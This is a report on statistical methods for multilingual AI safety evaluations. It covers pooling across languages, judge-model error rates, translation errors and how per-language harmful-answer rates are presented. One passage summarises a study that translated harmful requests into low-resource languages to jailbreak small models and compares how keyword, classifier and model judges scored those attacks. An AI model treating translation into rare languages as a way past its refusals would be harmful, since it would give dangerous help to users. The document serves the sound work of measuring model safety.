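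With five languages, how much a statistical model can improve the per-language estimates depends largely on the prior. Even if an evaluator knew the true rates in five randomly chosen languages exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among all languages would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. With 63 languages, it would run from 0.85 to 1.21 times (own calculation). *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages and estimated a standard deviation between languages of 8 to 9 accuracy points. It measured ability, so this figure cannot serve as a prior for safety.

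Two priors from the UK AI Security Institute differ widely. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits for the spread between domains. At a rate near 9%, this prior gives a 95% probability that *σ* is below about 1.7 points. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1 logit for the spread between prompts. Applied to languages at the same rate, it would give a 50% probability that *σ* is above roughly 6 points.

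For Gaikwad's five languages, the half-normal prior gives estimates from 9.2% to 9.4% and a 95% upper limit of about 1.5 points on *σ*. The exponential prior gives estimates from about 8.7% to 9.6% and an upper limit of about 5 points (own calculation, ignoring the shared prompts). Both priors keep the estimates close together, but the exponential prior allows for much more variation in the true rates.

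### Does pooling replace multiple-testing corrections?

Gelman and colleagues argue that a model like this usually makes the Holm correction and similar adjustments unnecessary. They rarely believe that a true difference is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about claims in the wrong direction, such as calling Swahili less safe than Tagalog when the reverse is true. A classical correction widens the intervals without moving the estimates, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates together faster than it narrows their uncertainty. As a result, the difference between two languages, measured in standard errors, shrinks to √*w* times its original size.

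A set of experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, resembles the multilingual case. Eight schools ran separate experiments, and the estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points. The standard errors were so large that the best estimate of the variance between schools was zero. A Bayesian model moved the estimates closer together, to between 5 and 11 points.

Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 versions of this study in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points. Uncorrected classical tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The Bayesian model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.

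Pooling can also detect more differences than a correction for multiple comparisons does. Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores between US states, where the true differences are large relative to the noise. Their model found differences between more pairs of states than the official method, which applies such a correction.

The simulations favour the model because they draw the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Holm's method does not need this assumption. The model's protection comes from shrinkage, so a Bayesian model that estimates each language separately lacks it.

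Comparisons with English need more care because English is outside the pooled group. If Tagalog's rate under the model is 9.3%, Tagalog differs from English about as clearly as the five languages together do, although a Fisher test comparing Tagalog alone with English gives p = 0.058. Most of the evidence for such a clear difference would come from answers in other languages.

### Three objections

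The most common complaint is that the estimates are sensitive to the prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that others can criticize a stated prior, and that evaluators can check beforehand whether data simulated from it look reasonable. Stating the prior helps, but it does not add information to the data from five languages. An evaluator should also fit the model with a tight and a wide prior and report both results.

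The model also assumes that the pooled languages are exchangeable, with no reason beforehand to expect a higher rate in one than another. This is doubtful because Hindi is the only one of the five that Meta supports. Pilditch warns that coarse evaluation groupings can hide differences in performance.

Gelman and colleagues address this by adding a predictor to the model, such as whether the developer supports a language, and pulling each estimate toward the rate predicted for similar languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues show that this can work with enough languages. Features such as script, language family and distance from English explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. Gaikwad's study has only one supported language, Hindi, so the model could not separate the effect of support from Hindi's other characteristics.

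The most important safety objection to pooling is that it could hide one exceptionally unsafe language. Suppose the 35 harmful answers had been split 4, 4, 4, 4 and 19, so that the last language had an observed rate of 25.3%. The simple variance estimate would give *σ* = 8.3 points and a pooled estimate of 23.1% for that language, which would still stand out. The exponential prior would give about the same result. But the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 would reduce the estimate to about 12% (own calculation), because it makes a large gap between languages so implausible that 75 answers are too few to outweigh it.

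The evaluator can use a distribution with heavier tails for the language effects, which shrinks small deviations strongly but large ones only a little. Readers should be able to see the unpooled counts, whichever statistical model the evaluator uses. A developer deciding whether to release a model in that language needs to see the 19 harmful answers.

### What HiBayES and NIST found

Luettgau and colleagues tested their framework on much larger data sets. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (interval 44 to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83 to 85%), close to the raw averages. The two domains are 1.8 logits apart, far more than expected under the half-normal prior, but the prior had little effect because there were thousands of answers. The overall estimate lay midway between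 the domains, whereas a simple average over all answers would be about 78% (own calculation) because most questions tested reasoning. That gain comes from weighting the domains equally, which does not require a Bayesian model.

In the second example, comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the framework found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests.

The third used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Most tasks were solved on every attempt or on none. A model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that did not. Safety evaluators who run each prompt several times should expect a similar pattern if the same few requests keep failing.

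The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as giving reliable evaluations with smaller data sets. These examples provide little evidence for that claim because their data sets were not very small. The GAIA data had only ten attempts per task and model but 11,650 observations in total, and the smallest benchmark in the other two examples had 257 questions.

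Luettgau and colleagues' framework treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is risky for small evaluations. Hindi and Yoruba both have 7 harmful answers out of 75, so their intervals coincide and they would count as equally safe under this rule. But the Newcombe interval for their difference runs from −9.9 to 9.9 points (own calculation).

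NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the 2026 report by Keller and colleagues, describes mixed models fitted to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave nearly the same estimates of performance on a wider population of questions as simple averages did, but with narrower intervals. Mixed models also provide ways to check some of their assumptions.

Mixed models can also separate data noise (variation between questions) from prediction noise (variation between answers to the same question). The tested language models scored roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies, but the table task had more data noise and less prediction noise. Separating the two requires several answers per question, and Gaikwad counted only one.

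### An item-response model with 1.9 million answers

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Zhang and colleagues extended it to several languages. For prompt *i*, model configuration *j* and language *l*, their model is

logit P(safe) = αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)].

A prompt is more difficult here if it is less likely to get a safe answer. The last three parameters with subscript *l* (δ, γ and τ) are fixed at zero for English. The table compares the number of free parameters in their study with the number the same model would need for Gaikwad's study (own calculation).

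| Parameter | Meaning | Zhang and colleagues | Gaikwad |
|---|---|---|---|
| θⱼ | Overall safety of the model | 61 | 1 |
| δⱼₗ | Change in the model's safety in a language | 549 | 5 |
| βᵢ | Difficulty of the prompt in English | 315 | 75 |
| γₗ | Difficulty of the language for all models | 9 | 5 |
| τᵢₗ | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | 2,835 | 375 |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | 315 | 75 |
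| Total | | 4,084 | 536 |

If there is only one model, α is the same for every prompt, and there is no τ, this becomes a version of the earlier logistic model with the signs reversed.

Zhang and colleagues had 610 answers for each prompt in each language. Gaikwad had one, so the full model would have to estimate 536 parameters from 450 answers, only 35 of them harmful. More prompts alone would not solve this. With only one model tested, δ and γ appear only as a difference, so the data cannot show whether Yoruba is difficult for models in general or for Llama in particular. One answer per prompt in each language also gives almost no information about τ, the extra difficulty of one request in one language. A Bayesian program would still return estimates, but they would mostly reflect the priors.

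Even 1.9 million answers do not fully determine the parameters, because raising γ for a language and lowering all its τ values by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values toward zero but lets a few stay large.

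The choice of anchors is a weak point. In simulations where half the prompts had a language-specific shift, 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts when the shifts went equally in both directions. When all the shifts made prompts harder, the figure was 60%, worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. With a mix of shifts modelled on the real data, it was 27%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the statistical model predicted results that were not used to fit it. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, for which guessing scores 0.5. On a random fifth of the data, the model scored 0.939 and the best simple predictor scored 0.894. On a language left out of the fitting data, the model scored 0.875, while predictors based on each language's past rate did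 no better than chance. On a new family of language models, however, the statistical model scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 scored by a table of past rates for each prompt and language.

### When a small evaluation should use a model

For one model, a handful of languages and one answer per prompt, exact tests and separate Wilson intervals are enough. Neither Gaikwad's main question, whether English differs from the other languages on average, nor a planned comparison of two languages requires an estimate of how much the languages vary. The within-prompt permutation test already accounts for the languages sharing the same requests.

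A mixed model is worth the effort when the evaluator wants estimates for many languages. Twenty is a reasonable minimum, because with 20 known rates the interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times the observed value (own calculation). It is also useful when several systems answer the same prompts, since combining their answers shows which prompts are hard.

Unequal sample sizes are another good reason to use partial pooling. If poor translations leave only 20 usable prompts in one language and 75 in each of the others, that language's rate will often be extreme by chance. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between languages, partial pooling would give that language's own rate a weight of 18%, while each other language's own rate would get 44% (own calculation).

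## How far can labelling and translation errors change the result?

The intervals, tests and models in the previous sections treat every label as correct. They account for chance variation in which 75 requests were drawn, but not for a judge that flags harmless answers or a translation program that mistranslates a dangerous request.

### Equal and unequal errors

A judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of truly safe answers that it passes, so its false-positive rate is 1 − *Sp*. If *p* is the true harmful-response rate, the judge will on average flag a share

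*r* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

of the answers. The first term counts the correct flags and the second the false ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also gives the formula in a second form:

*r* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*p* + (1 − *Sp*).

If the judge has the same error rates in all languages, the last term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from another, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. True rates of 4% in English and 12% elsewhere would then appear as 8% and 14%, a gap of 6 points instead of 8. Equal error rates therefore make real differences harder to detect, but they don't create false differences, because two languages with the same true rate would still have the same flagged rate on average.

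Labelling errors that differ between languages can create an apparent gap where none exists. Suppose that in every language the true rate is 2% and the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, but it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 8% in the other languages. The flagged rates would be 2.6% and 9.4%. With Gaikwad's sample sizes, the one-sided pooled test would be significant in about two out of three evaluations. With ten times as many prompts, it would be significant almost every time (own calculation).

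A judge's errors can also hide a real difference between languages. If the judge never flags a safe answer, but catches every harmful answer in English and only half of those in another language, it will miss half the harm in the second language. True rates of 10% in English and 20% in the other language will then both be measured as 10%.

### How many wrong labels would overturn Gaikwad's result?

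Gaikwad acknowledges that the study did not check for errors by the judge. An evaluator can still use the published counts for a tipping-point analysis, which involves changing labels until the conclusion no longer holds.

If some of the 35 flagged answers were really safe, the one-sided p-value for the pooled comparison would stay below 0.05 with up to 18 false flags (p = 0.042) and exceed it with 19 (p = 0.051). The result therefore survives as long as about half the flags are right. It is much more sensitive to harmful English answers that the judge missed. One such answer would raise the p-value to 0.009, two would raise it to 0.035, and three to 0.092. The two kinds of error also add up (own calculation):

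| Harmful English answers missed | False flags in the other languages that still leave p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | up to 18 |
| 1 | up to 10 |
| 2 | up to 2 |
| 3 | none; p is already 0.092 |

If the evaluator doubles the one-sided p-value, the result survives 15 false flags or one missed answer, but not two.

The separate results for Swahili, Bengali, Hindi and Yoruba are far more fragile. They all fail the Holm correction if two flags are false, one in Swahili and one in Bengali, because the smallest adjusted p-value then rises from 0.032 to 0.067 and the procedure stops at the first step. One missed answer in English would raise that p-value to 0.17 (own calculation).

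If the judge wrongly flagged about 9% of safe answers in the other languages and none in English, this would produce the whole gap even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Eighteen false flags, slightly above 5% of the 358 answers that would then be safe, would be enough to make the pooled result non-significant (own calculation). The judge could not have had a 9% false-positive rate in English as well, because it would then have flagged about seven of the 75 English answers instead of none.

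Such an error is a concern because Meta does not support the judge in four of the five languages, but two features of the counts make it less plausible. Hindi, the one supported language, had seven flags, the same as the average of the other four. A uniform false-positive rate of 9.3% would also have produced about 23 flags on standard requests and 12 on contextual ones, whereas the judge flagged 11 and 24. False flags alone could explain the gap only if the judge were much more prone to them on contextual requests. That is possible, because contextual requests come with a passage that may itself contain alarming text, but it is a more specific error than the judge being generally weak in Yoruba.

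Missed harmful answers in English are a less likely explanation, although three would be enough. A judge that catches half of all harmful answers has a one in eight chance of missing all three. But if it also caught only half in the other languages, the 35 answers flagged there would imply about 70 harmful ones, and the true gap would be larger than the observed one. Missed answers would undermine the result only if the judge were worse in English than in the other languages.

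### How often judges and people disagree

Judge errors do differ between languages in practice. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, give the full results of the ten-language exercise by government institutes mentioned at the start. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, used a third model as the judge, and had people check its labels. In six languages, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers:

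| Language | Labels on which judge and reviewers differed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The rate was 5% or less for English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. Most often, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

The direction of the errors matters more than the disagreement rate, which does not show it. The Japanese team published the full counts for one data set of 400 answers per model. Human reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, of which the judge caught 41, and 30 from the second, of which it caught 11. The judge never flagged an answer that the reviewers had accepted. Its specificity was therefore close to 100%, but its sensitivity was only 51% for the first model and 37% for the second.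 An evaluator who relied on the judge would have reported that 10.3% and 2.8% of answers were unacceptable, instead of 20.3% and 7.5% (own calculation).

The Kenyan team found the opposite error in Kiswahili, where the judge marked some safe answers as unsafe. The team did not report how many. The same judge made the first language look safer than it was and may have made Kiswahili look less safe, and errors like these can create a difference between the two languages.

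The human labels in this exercise are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they looked again. The Japanese team notes that reviewers could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had labelled it, which may have pulled their labels toward the judge's. The headline figures also seem to combine labels for acceptability and refusal. The French team reports agreement on acceptability for 97% of tasks, but more frequent disagreement, about 8% on two of the data sets, over whether an answer was a refusal. The French figure of 8.3% therefore cannot be read as an error rate for harmfulness alone. The Japanese team tested in the period up to February 2025, and newer judges may do better.

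More recently, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used GPT-4o to rate the harmfulness of answers on a five-point scale, first in the original language and then in English translation. In the main experiment, the share labelled harmful rose after translation from 46.6% to 57.1% for 163 Igbo answers and from 51.4% to 58.8% for 148 Swahili answers. In a second experiment, the Igbo share rose by a similar amount, but the Swahili share hardly changed. Nobody who reads Igbo checked either set of labels, so GPT-4o may have missed harmful answers in the original Igbo, or the translation may have made safe answers look harmful.

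The choice of judge also changed the rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o in all four languages compared, and the two agreed on 73% to 86% of answers. Differences between conditions were more stable. When four commercial models had to reply in the language of the web page instead of English, the rate of harmful answers rose by 7.1 points under GPT-4o's labels and 5.4 points under GPT-5.5's labels for the same answers. A difference of that size between judges would matter little to Gaikwad's pooled comparison but could easily change the result of a comparison between two languages.

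### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for answers that neither refuse nor help. A model with poor Somali may reply in the wrong language, repeat the question or produce gibberish. Dahir labelled such answers "unclear", a label that applied to none of the English answers but most of the Somali ones. The next table shows how the gap between the languages depends on how unclear answers are treated. Each model answered 100 requests per language. We calculated the gaps ourselves, and a positive gap means a higher rate in Somali.

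| Model | Complied: English | Complied: Somali | Unclear: Somali | Gap if unclear is safe | Gap if unclear is harmful | Gap without unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 12 | 81 | 12 points | 93 points | 63 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 points | 40 points | 14 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 71 | 0 points | 71 points | 10 points |
| Aya-23-8B | 17 | 4 | 91 | −13 points | 78 points | 27 points |

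Llama complied with 12 of the 93 Somali requests that it did not refuse. Aya has one of the largest gaps in refusals, but it complied with harmful requests more often in English than in Somali, so whether it is less safe in Somali depends on whether the evaluator chose to measure refusal or compliance.

Excluding the unclear answers leaves only nine Somali answers from Aya and 19 from Llama. These may also come from the requests that each model understood best, so they are not comparable with the full English list.

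Some answers labelled as compliance were of doubtful use. Dahir reread all 30 such answers in the Somali set and found nine coherent passages in Somali, all written by Gemma. The rest were short assertions, technical text in mixed languages, or repetitive and ungrammatical Somali. To test whether the models could write useful Somali, Dahir also gave them 50 harmless requests. Llama stayed on topic in 6% of its answers and was helpful in 2%, compared with 62% and 32% for Gemma, so much of Llama's apparent safety in Somali probably comes from its inability to answer.

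The tool-use study found the same problem with other small models. When four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to answer in Igbo, an automated audit classified only 9% of their non-harmful answers as refusals and 70% as failures to produce a usable answer. For the commercial models, 81% were refusals. Improving the Igbo of models like the four small ones may make them more dangerous in that language, and a low harmful-response rate does not reveal this risk.

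Gaikwad's judge has only two labels, so an incoherent answer in Yoruba probably counts as safe. The 9.3% would then understate how often the model failed to refuse, and the published table does not show by how much.

Crude judges make the opposite mistake and count failed attacks as successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small models. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the four versions worked. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%, and Qwen3-30B, instructed to look for specific and convincing harmful help, gave 2.7%. The researchers also read the 50 final answers that the classifier's scoring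 model had selected from one of the small models. Of these, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is clearly not a successful attack. None of the three methods had been validated in this setting, so the lowest figure is not necessarily right.

### Errors in the translated requests

Translation errors can raise or lower a rate before any response is judged. If a tenth of the translated requests lose their harmful meaning and get harmless answers, a true rate of 12% appears as 10.8%. Errors of this kind make other languages look safer than English. A clumsy translation may also obscure the danger in a request enough that the model answers it instead of refusing, which raises the rate.

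Gaikwad partly checked this by keeping only prompts for which two translators gave sufficiently similar text, measured by the overlap of short character sequences. The per-language rates moved by at most 2.4 points, which is small compared with the pooled gap of 9.3 points. But 2.4 points is about two harmful answers out of 75, and two fewer flags could be enough to overturn the separate results for the four languages. The filter can also keep prompts where both translators made the same mistake.

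In the tool-use study, model judges compared each translated request with its English source. Across ten models, the share of harmful requests for which a model fetched a web page was 27.5 percentage points higher in Igbo than in English. With only the translations that passed the strictest check, the difference was 23.3 points. Poor translations may therefore explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

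An accurate translation can still change what counts as harmful. The Canadian reviewers in the joint exercise judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A request to reproduce the poem was intended to test copyright protection, but under Canadian law reproducing it was legal. Before reviewers start labelling, evaluators need to decide which country's rules apply.

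### Correcting a rate for judge error

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, the formula for the flagged rate can be solved for the true one:

*p* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and several recent papers apply it to model judges. The evaluator estimates *Se* and *Sp* from a validation sample, a set of answers that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the validation sample that shortens the interval.

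*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For the Japanese answers in the joint exercise, the denominator would be 0.51 for one model and 0.37 for the other. Dividing by these numbers makes an interval 2.0 or 2.7 times as wide, even before the evaluator allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

When harmful-response rates are low, uncertainty in specificity is an even greater problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, validated a model that classified pairs of items from different reviews as similar or not. The model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its observed false-positive rate was 3.2% (Wilson interval 1.1% to 9.0%). If Gaikwad had obtained the same numbers from a validation sample of non-English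 answers, the corrected pooled rate would be 7.3%, but it could range from 0.5% to 9.6% as the false-positive rate varied within that interval (own calculation). The peer-review study handled this uncertainty by drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity, along with a new sample of papers, in each of 10,000 bootstrap resamples. A multilingual evaluator could do the same with prompts instead of papers.

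More fundamentally, an evaluator needs a validation sample in every language. Applying one pair of error rates to all languages would increase Gaikwad's gap from 9.3 to 11.1 points, because the correction would ignore differences in error rates between languages, which might have caused the gap. It would also give an impossible English rate of −3.8% (own calculation). The peer-review study had to make a similar assumption, which it describes as plausible but untested, because its validation sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human.

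The judge's error rates may also differ between models. In the Japanese evaluation, correcting the second model's rate with the judge's sensitivity for the first would have given 5.4%, but people found 7.5%. The difference between the two sensitivities could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2), but samples with 81 and 30 harmful answers are too small to show that the sensitivities are equal (own calculation).

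An alternative is to have people label some of the answers from the evaluation itself. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator of this type. For a judge with two labels, it amounts to

rate = (share flagged × share of flags confirmed) + (share not flagged × share of those found harmful on checking).

In Tagalog, the judge flagged five of 75 answers. If a native speaker confirmed four of the flags, then read 20 of the 70 unflagged answers and found one harmful, the estimated rate would be 10.0%, with 5.3% from flagged answers and 4.7% from unflagged ones. The 4.7% has a standard error of about 4.5 points because it depends on a single harmful answer (own calculation). This method does not require the judge to err equally across languages or models, but the estimate is imprecise when the speaker reads few unflagged answers.

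### Checks that a small study can afford

Testing the direction of a gap takes less work than estimating each rate. The only labelling errors that could overturn Gaikwad's pooled result are false flags in the other languages and harmful answers that the judge missed in English. Harmful answers missed in the other languages would only widen the gap. Native speakers would therefore have to read only the 35 flagged answers in those languages (five to eight per language), and an English speaker would have to read all 75 English answers, for a total of 110.

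An evaluator who also wants to publish the rates should add a random sample of unflagged answers in each language. The result needs cautious wording because even if a reviewer checks 20 of the 70 unflagged Tagalog answers and finds none harmful, as many as eight of the 70 could still be harmful, more than the judge flagged (own calculation). Mixing the sample with the flagged answers and hiding the judge's labels also keeps reviewers from simply confirming what the judge decided.

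The judge's labels matched Dahir's on all 74 answers compared, but only six of those were cases of compliance. With so few cases, full agreement is compatible with a judge that recognises as few as 61% of such answers (one-sided 95% limit, own calculation). Dahir had also translated the prompts and could see the judge's label and reasoning, and describes the exercise as a consistency check rather than independent validation.

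Adding a second judge takes little work, since it can label all 450 answers without human help. It should come from a different developer, because related models are more likely to make the same mistakes. The evaluator can then send the disagreements to native speakers. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because both may accept any answer that opens with a warning.

The evaluator should also count unclear answers separately in each language and calculate the main comparison twice, once treating them as safe and once as harmful. If the conclusion changes, the evaluator can send the model a few dozen harmless requests in each language to check whether it can answer in that language at all.

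## How should per-language results be presented?

Some readers will look only at the headline, the main table and perhaps a chart. If the table gives 10.7% for Swahili and 6.7% for Tagalog, they may conclude that the model is more dangerous in Swahili, even if the methods section warns against that conclusion. The evaluator can prevent many such misreadings by carefully choosing which numbers to print, their order and how many decimal places to show.

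### A form for the results

The main claim should come first, with its counts, the interval for the difference, and the test and its direction. For Gaikwad's data, it could read:

> Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave answers labelled harmful to 35 of 375 requests (9%) in five non-English languages combined, and to 0 of 75 in English. The difference is 9 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 13, Newcombe's method). Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.003, calculated by doubling the one-sided value.

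The table follows (own calculation of the intervals):

| Language | Standard | Contextual | All requests | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0/50 | 0/25 | 0/75 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| Bengali | 4/50 | 4/25 | 8/75 | 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Hindi | 2/50 | 5/25 | 7/75 | 9% | 5% to 18% |
| Swahili | 2/50 | 6/25 | 8/75 | 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Tagalog | 2/50 | 3/25 | 5/75 | 7% | 3% to 15% |
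| Yoruba | 1/50 | 6/25 | 7/75 | 9% | 5% to 18% |
| Five languages, pooled | 11/250 | 24/125 | 35/375 | 9% | 7% to 13% |

> The intervals are Wilson intervals, not corrected for multiple comparisons. Every language received the same 75 requests, machine-translated from English. Llama-Guard-3-1B labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked the labels. The evaluator also ran 25 copyright requests per language but excluded them from the results. The paper does not mention a plan written in advance. The pooled comparison is the main test, and any test of a single language is exploratory.

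Every cell has a denominator, so readers can check the percentages, apply a different method, or notice that a language has lost some of its prompts. Gaikwad printed percentages with Wilson intervals and put the sample sizes in the column headings. Readers can work out the counts from these, but only because no language lost any prompts. The paper gives intervals for the separate cells but not for the totals over 75 prompts. To one decimal place, the Wilson intervals for those totals are 5.5% to 19.7% for 8 of 75 and 2.9% to 14.7% for 5 of 75.

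When a rate is based on 75 answers, each answer changes it by 1.3 percentage points, so a decimal place adds no useful information. Larger evaluations with rates near zero do need decimals, because 3 harmful answers out of 1,000 would otherwise appear as 0%.

The table lists English first, then the other languages alphabetically. Sorting them by rate would create a ranking that the data cannot support, and the order would change with each new model. Grouping by a property known beforehand, such as whether the developer supports the language, works equally well.

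The interval of 4 to 13 points does not account for the shared prompts. An evaluator who has the answers to each request should report an interval that does.

Gaikwad also argues that a benchmark release should state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and does not represent. For this experiment, one more sentence in the note would be enough, such as "All the requests come from an English list, and nobody adapted them to local law or slang."

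### Dots, bars and maps

A plot of these results needs a dot for each rate and a line for its interval:

```
                    0%        5%        10%       15%       20%
English       0/75  o----------
Bengali       8/75             ----------o------------------
Hindi         7/75           ----------o-----------------
Swahili       8/75             ----------o------------------
Tagalog       5/75        -------o----------------
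Yoruba        7/75           ----------o-----------------

Other five  35/375                -----o------
```

The languages are in the same order as in the table, with the counts beside their names, and a gap separates the pooled rate from the per-language rates. The long lines show how uncertain the rates marked by the five dots are.

Overlap between two intervals is a poor test of whether the rates differ, but readers will still be tempted to compare each language's interval with the English one. A second panel can show each language's difference from English, with a vertical line at zero. Newcombe's intervals would run from 3.6 to 19.7 percentage points for Bengali and Swahili, 2.5 to 18.0 for Hindi and Yoruba, and 0.5 to 14.7 for Tagalog (own calculation). All five lie above zero, even though Fisher's test for Tagalog gives p = 0.058. The caption therefore has to include the method used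 and a note that the intervals are not corrected for five comparisons.

A bar chart draws attention to the length of each bar, which depends only on the observed rate. A difference of three answers would make the Swahili bar 60% longer than the Tagalog bar. English would have no bar, which could mean either a perfect score or missing data. If the chart includes intervals, dark bars can also hide the lower half of each interval line.

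Coloured maps have no room for intervals, and they turn small differences into sharp boundaries. If the colour changes at 10%, Bengali and Swahili are shaded darker than Hindi and Yoruba, although the two pairs differ by only one answer. The size of a coloured area depends on geography. A map with one colour per country also cannot show that many people in India speak Bengali rather than Hindi, or that many Swahili speakers also write to a model in English.

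### Should an evaluator withhold very imprecise rates?

Official statistics agencies often leave out rates that they consider too unreliable to print. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules of the main US agency for health statistics. The agency wanted a rule that it could apply automatically to large tables with no room for intervals. For a simple sample, the rule works as follows:

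1. Withhold the rate if it is based on fewer than 30 observations.
2. Otherwise, calculate the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. Withhold the rate if the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more, and print it if the width is 5 points or less.
3. For widths in between, divide the width by the rate. Withhold the rate if the result is more than 130%.
4. If the count is zero and the rate has not already failed, send it to a reviewer, who decides whether to print it.

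Applied to Gaikwad's data, the rule gives (own calculation):

| Rate | Clopper–Pearson interval | Width divided by rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba, contextual: 6 of 25 | 9.4% to 45.1% | 149% | Withhold |
| Bengali, standard: 4 of 50 | 2.2% to 19.2% | 213% | Withhold |
| Swahili, all: 8 of 75 | 4.7% to 19.9% | 143% | Withhold |
| English, all: 0 of 75 | 0% to 4.8% | Undefined | Review |
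| Five languages, pooled: 35 of 375 | 6.6% to 12.7% | 66% | Print |

The agency would not print a rate for the Yoruba cell, because it has only 25 prompts and its interval would also be too wide. Nor would it print rates for any of the five non-English totals. It would print a rate for a language with 75 prompts only if at least ten answers (13%) were harmful (own calculation).

Even the pooled rate may be too imprecise to publish. For surveys that sample people in clusters, Parker and colleagues replace the sample size with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. If the 35 harmful answers came from only ten different requests, the 375 answers would be only as precise as about 91 independent ones. The interval's width would then be about 140% of the rate, so the agency would withhold the rate (own calculation).

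The rule's result also depends on whether the evaluator reports harmful or safe answers. In Swahili, 8 of 75 answers were harmful (11%) and 67 were safe (89%). The interval is equally wide for both rates, but its width is only 17% of the safe rate, so the safe rate passes (own calculation). Parker and colleagues noticed this problem and decided that the agency should print the rate that passes, with a footnote that its complement may be unreliable. A developer could exploit the rule to publish the reassuring 89% and omit the 11%.

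The agency allows exceptions to the rule in short reports, where analysts can argue for keeping an unreliable rate with a footnote. Parker and colleagues also suggest combining subgroups when planning a table, as a pooled comparison does. The CDC, the agency's parent body, has applied the standards to selected data in its report *Health, United States* since the 2017 edition.

In the talk *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, Parker (2022), the agency's director of research and methodology, lists arguments for and against withholding imprecise estimates. The arguments for withholding them are that infographics and social media posts have no room for measures of precision, that misread statistics reflect badly on the agency, and that nearly all the withheld estimates are available to anyone who analyses the agency's public data files. The arguments against are that an imprecise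 estimate can still be informative, and that small groups may never meet the usual standard even though decisions about them require data.

The argument about public data files matters most for safety evaluations. A researcher can usually calculate a rate that the health agency leaves out of a table from the public data file, but if a developer leaves out the Yoruba result and publishes no data file, nobody outside the company can recover it. Languages with few translators and poor machine translation will also tend to have the fewest usable prompts, so a minimum sample size would mostly hide results for the languages evaluators know least about.

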